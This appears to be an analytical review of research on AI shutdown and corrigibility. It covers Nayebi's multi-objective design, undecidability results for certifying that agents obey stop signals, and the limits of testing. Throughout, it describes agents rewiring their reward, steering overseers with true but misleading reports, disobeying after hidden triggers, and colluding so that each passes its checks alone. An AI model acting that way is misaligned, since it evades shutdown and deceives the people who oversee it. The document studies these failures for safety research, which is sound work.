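- The action REWIRE replaces every later reward with a constant more than twice as large as any ordinary reward.
- In some catastrophic states, the agent still earns positive rewards.

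No such agent can meet all five of the 2015 desiderata in every world of this kind. If continuing is worth more than 0, the agent doesn't choose OFF. If ordinary rewards are at most 1 per step and γ is 0.9, an ordinary run is worth at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Rewiring the reward to 2.1 per step is worth 21, so the agent rewires it. The agent also goes through a catastrophic state if a large enough reward lies behind it.

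The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions, including that OFF always gives a reward of 0, which prevents designers from rewarding the agent for shutting down. Nayebi's own design also adds its objectives into a single stream of rewards. According to the 2026 version, the weights make the safety objectives dominate the task. But the impossibility proof would still apply to the weighted sum if an action could replace that sum with a larger constant. The design avoids this result because its proofs concern a game without such an action.

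### Five objectives in order of priority

In the basic game, the agent has an action in mind and three options. It can wait for the human's approval, act without approval (which also disables the off switch), or turn itself off. If it waits, the human answers "on" or "off". The agent can also send her a message. It has five objectives:

1. **Deference**: 1 for waiting, −1 for acting alone or turning itself off.
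2. **Switch access**: a penalty of up to 1 for changing the expected chance that the off switch works.
3. **Truthfulness**: 1 if every sentence in the message is true, −1 otherwise.
4. **Low impact**: a penalty of up to 1 for changing how well a range of other goals could be achieved.
5. **Task**: the ordinary usefulness of the outcome, between −B and B.

The agent maximizes the weighted sum of the five. The weights have to be far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for a failure in deference, truthfulness or impact. Suppose B is 1 and the smallest possible impact penalty is 0.5. The weights 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 then meet Nayebi's conditions:

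- Waiting scores at least 10 − 6 − 5 − 1 = −2, even if the message is false, the impact is as large as possible and the task goes as badly as it can.
- Acting alone scores at most −10 + 6 + 1 = −3.

The best policy therefore always waits. Similar comparisons show that it also sends only true messages, minimizes its impact, and pursues the task within those limits.

The rules of the game assume that "off" from either player shuts the agent down, so the theorem proves only that the agent asks. Similarly, the switch is preserved because waiting never disables it in this game, and the proof doesn't use the penalty for changing switch access. A real robot of this kind would still need something like a monitor to make "off" take effect. It would also need approval for every action, which at one command per second means 28,800 approvals in an eight-hour shift.

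The agent can steer the human through its choice of message. Among the true, low-impact messages, it picks the one that leads to the most task value, taking into account how each would change the human's answer. It could therefore choose a true report that leaves out a worn brake pad. The 2026 version relies on the low-impact objective to block misleading truths, and suggests including a quantity meant to penalize any change in the probability that the switch is pressed. But the formula for that quantity takes the highest probability over everything the environment might do, so it measures whether somebody *could* press the switch, which a reassuring report doesn't change.

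### Subagents, repeated rounds and errors

In the longer version of the game, which has T rounds, the agent can start subagents. Nayebi requires each subagent to be corrigible and secures this by defining the "spawn" action so that every subagent inherits the five objectives. Inheritance is therefore a rule about how subagents are created, like the rule that nothing may start unregistered. The theorem doesn't show that an agent would include the objectives if it were free to leave them out. It also doesn't cover a script that the agent writes with an ordinary command, unless the model's definition of spawning includes this.

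Real agents would have to learn the objectives, and would learn them imperfectly. Let ε<sub>model</sub> be the largest error in the learned weighted sum, and ε<sub>ctrl</sub> the amount by which the agent's policy falls short of the best one. In a single round, the probability that the agent acts without approval, turns itself off, lies or has an avoidable impact is at most

**(ε<sub>ctrl</sub> + 4ε<sub>model</sub>) × (1/Δ<sub>1</sub> + 1/Δ<sub>2</sub> + 1/Δ<sub>3</sub>)**

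The Δs are safety margins that depend on the weights. With the weights above, they are 1, 5 and 0.5, so the second factor is 3.2. If both errors are 0.01, the bound is 0.05 × 3.2 = 0.16, or 16%.

The paper's abstract describes the error as mean-squared error, but the theorem requires the error to be small in *every* possible history. A learned objective can be accurate on average but badly wrong in the rare emergency when somebody needs to stop the robot.

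Over several rounds, the requirements become much harder to meet. Replacing an unapproved action with a request for approval gains at least Δ<sub>1</sub> in that round, but may reduce later rewards by up to

**ε<sub>0</sub> = 2B<sub>max</sub> · γ/(1 − γ)**

where B<sub>max</sub> is the largest possible reward in one round. All three margins have to exceed ε<sub>0</sub>. Even with the best choice of weights, the smallest margin stays below a fifth of B<sub>max</sub>, so γ has to be below 1/11. Such an agent values a reward in the next round at less than a tenth of the same reward now, which would make it a poor planner. Nayebi suggests clipping rewards if γ is larger. But the safety objectives make up most of the reward, so clipping might reduce the margins too.

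The bound also multiplies the errors by 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + ..., with one term for each round. For γ below 1/11, this factor exceeds 2.5 billion after ten rounds. If the objectives and the planning are exact, the probability of failure is zero for any number of rounds, but with realistic errors the bound soon exceeds 1 and no longer constrains that probability.

The theorem also covers the gradual loss of oversight, which Nayebi represents as a meter from 0 to 1. If the agent commits none of the failures above, the probability that the meter ever exceeds λ is at most exp(−λ²/2T), where T is the number of rounds. For λ = 0.9 and T = 10, this upper bound is 96%.

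The 2025 version calls the framework "implementable" and proposes signals that developers could already measure in language models, such as the probability of a stop token as a measure of deference. But the 2026 version says the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models.

### "Halts within k steps" and "never disobeys"

Developers also need to check agents that don't follow this design, including ones that an attacker has modified. How much they can find out depends on how broad the question is. A narrow question is whether the robot halts within k steps of a signal that arrives at step 50, given a particular series of sensor readings. A broad one is whether the robot ever fails to halt within k steps of a signal.

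| What the developers check | This signal, with these readings | Does it ever disobey? |
|---|---|---|
| A finite model | a search decides | a search decides |
| An arbitrary program, with no time limit | simulation for 50 + k steps decides | no method works for every program |
| An arbitrary program, for a fixed number of steps | simulation decides | simulating every possible input decides |

The warehouse robot's model has eight running states and one halted state. Pairing these with the monitor's four states gives at most 36 combinations. A computer can start from the initial state and search for a run that reaches *violated*. If the search finds none, no run of any length breaks the rule, because every run only moves between these combinations. But each additional yes-or-no fact in the model can double the number of combinations, so twenty more facts can bring it to about 38 million.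 The result also applies only to the model.

Nayebi's argument for arbitrary programs uses the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no method answers this for every program. For any program P, one can build a warehouse robot that runs P in the background, obeys every stop signal until P finishes, and ignores them afterwards. This robot can disobey if and only if P finishes, so a method that could always tell whether a robot can disobey would also solve the halting problem.

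Rice's theorem generalizes this. No method can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property, unless the property holds for all programs or for none. People can still prove that many particular programs obey shutdown commands.

No one yet knows how to prove certain short programs safe or unsafe. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes one that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and does something forbidden if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. A robot could be programmed to ignore stop signals on the same condition. It would never disobey if Goldbach's conjecture is true, but mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted the conjecture.

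Fixing the number of steps removes this obstacle, but there can still be too many possible inputs to try. If the robot runs for 100 steps and the only input is one press of the button, there are 100 moments to try. If a camera also gives one yes-or-no reading per step, there are 2<sup>100</sup> possible series of readings for each of those moments.

Nayebi claims that checking is nevertheless feasible over a limited horizon, with a randomized method whose running time grows only moderately with the size of the problem. But an agent counts as safe only if its probability of a violation within the horizon is exactly zero, and sampling can't distinguish zero from 2<sup>−100</sup>. An agent could also treat its random choices as a proposed solution to a logic puzzle and disobey only if the solution is correct. A fast check for exactly zero would then solve every such puzzle quickly, which most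 computer scientists think is impossible. A more defensible claim is that sampling can show, with a stated confidence, that violations within the horizon are rare.

### What the 2026 impossibility papers prove

Pérez-Acle studies a gatekeeper that reads each program before it runs and applies one of three rules: the program must never perform a forbidden action, its output must not depend on a secret, or it must eventually answer every request. The gatekeeper may use any finite rulebook, as long as a machine can check the evidence for each verdict in finite time.

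Evidence can confirm every violation of the rule against forbidden actions, but no proof system can certify all the programs that comply with it without also certifying some that don't. For the other two rules, this limit applies to certifying violating programs as well as compliant ones.

None of the three is a shutdown rule, but two closely resemble one. "Halts within k steps of every signal" behaves like the ban on forbidden actions. Testing possible signals one by one will eventually expose any violation, but can't confirm that there are none. "Eventually halts after every signal" behaves like the duty to answer requests, so neither compliance nor violation can always be confirmed. Adding a deadline therefore helps with checking before deployment as well as with monitoring.

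For any correct rulebook, Pérez-Acle also constructs a safe program that the rulebook cannot certify. The program searches for evidence that the rulebook certifies it as safe, and performs the forbidden action if it finds any. If the rulebook certified the program, the rulebook would be wrong. A correct rulebook therefore never certifies it, so the program finds no evidence and never performs the forbidden action. The program is only slightly longer than the rulebook's checking code.

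A time limit of T steps makes all three rules decidable. But a checker that is always right needs about T steps on some programs, because a program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. In the worst case, checking a program in advance therefore takes about as long as running it in a sandbox that blocks the forbidden action. This favors monitors, which don't have to predict what a program will do.

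Such programs rarely occur by chance. In a test on 2.2 million random programs, only 1.6% performed the forbidden action. Watching for 8 steps missed up to 30% of these, depending on program length, but watching for 128 steps missed none. The theorem matters most when a program's author is trying to defeat the checker, so this result offers little reassurance about an agent that wants to avoid shutdown and writes its own scripts.

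In *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) study agents in which a language model sends programs to a computer to run and receives the results. They define an agent as unsafe if it ever requests a program that does the same thing as a known dangerous program. They prove that no algorithm can predict, for every agent, whether it will do this, and that no filter can block all such programs without also blocking harmless ones. A list of approved tools doesn't help if it includes an interpreter, since the agent can pass the dangerous program to the interpreter as data.

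Their paper contains no stop rule either, and the result about filters doesn't apply to one. A stop rule forbids `drive(bay=4)` after a stop, even if the same call was allowed a moment earlier. A monitor can enforce this rule perfectly by refusing every call after a stop, without working out what any call would do. The result about prediction does apply, because an agent could start ignoring stop signals once some tool returns an answer.

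Franco and Gershenson also prove that agents that are safe on their own can be unsafe together, so certifying each agent separately doesn't certify the group. In the warehouse, the door program might obey every stop signal unless the route planner has sent it the number 7. The door program would pass every test in isolation, and so would the planner, since sending a number breaks no rule.

### Building a system that can be checked

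Despite these results, engineers can still choose to build only systems that they can check. Pérez-Acle cites Melo and colleagues, who study restricted architectures with fixed-length inputs, for which exact evaluation is possible. A gatekeeper needs a checkable list that contains every program it must admit and none that it must refuse, so it doesn't have to judge every program. The verifier for eBPF, a system for extending an operating system's kernel, works this way and rejects any extension that it can't prove safe.

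Such a list also excludes some safe programs. Pérez-Acle tested the simplest one, which admits only systems that contain no forbidden action, on every system of a few small sizes. The share of safe systems it admitted fell from 71.9% for systems with three states to 47.3% for those with five.

Rules that require a visible action are easier to certify. For example, evidence can show that a program registers with the monitor before doing anything else, because nothing the program does later can undo this. Evidence can't show in general that a program never ignores a signal.

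In the warehouse, the brake controller and the monitor can easily be small enough to check. To be checkable, a language-model agent would have to lose much of what makes it useful, such as writing and running its own scripts. Limits on the agent's running time, context length and the size of the values it handles would make Franco and Gershenson's problem decidable, but removing any one of them makes it undecidable. Even with all three limits, the problem is PSPACE-complete. It is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and all known methods for solving it can take exponentially long.

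A program that is certain to finish may still disobey a stop signal. If it always ends after 10,000 steps, it can ignore a signal at step 10 and run for another 9,990, so the limit guarantees only that the disobedience will end.

### What finitely many tests leave open

If nobody can prove that an agent obeys, developers have to rely on tests. Franco and Gershenson calculate how many observations a tester needs if the tester can see only how the agent responds in each context. If a context holds up to L numbers, each between 0 and B, a test that is right about every agent needs at least

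**(B + 1)<sup>L</sup> + L − 1**

observations. For a context of ten digits, this is 10,000,000,009. The proof uses an agent that passes through every possible full context before it repeats one. If the tester leaves out a single context, another agent could behave identically everywhere else and make a dangerous request there.

Stop tests have the same limit. Suppose the robot has halted on time in 10,000 tests. That result is equally consistent with a robot that always obeys and one that disobeys only when it is carrying one particular order, or only after a date that hasn't come yet. More tests can rule out some of these conditions, but no finite number can rule out all of them.

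Developers can settle for the weaker claim that disobedience is improbable for the inputs they expect. Franco and Gershenson consider a definition of this kind and point out that it fails when someone deliberately searches for the input that triggers the danger. Like test presses, it also fails when the agent chooses when to disobey. If a stop controller has 36 combinations, a search can cover them all, leaving the agent no untested condition in which to disobey.
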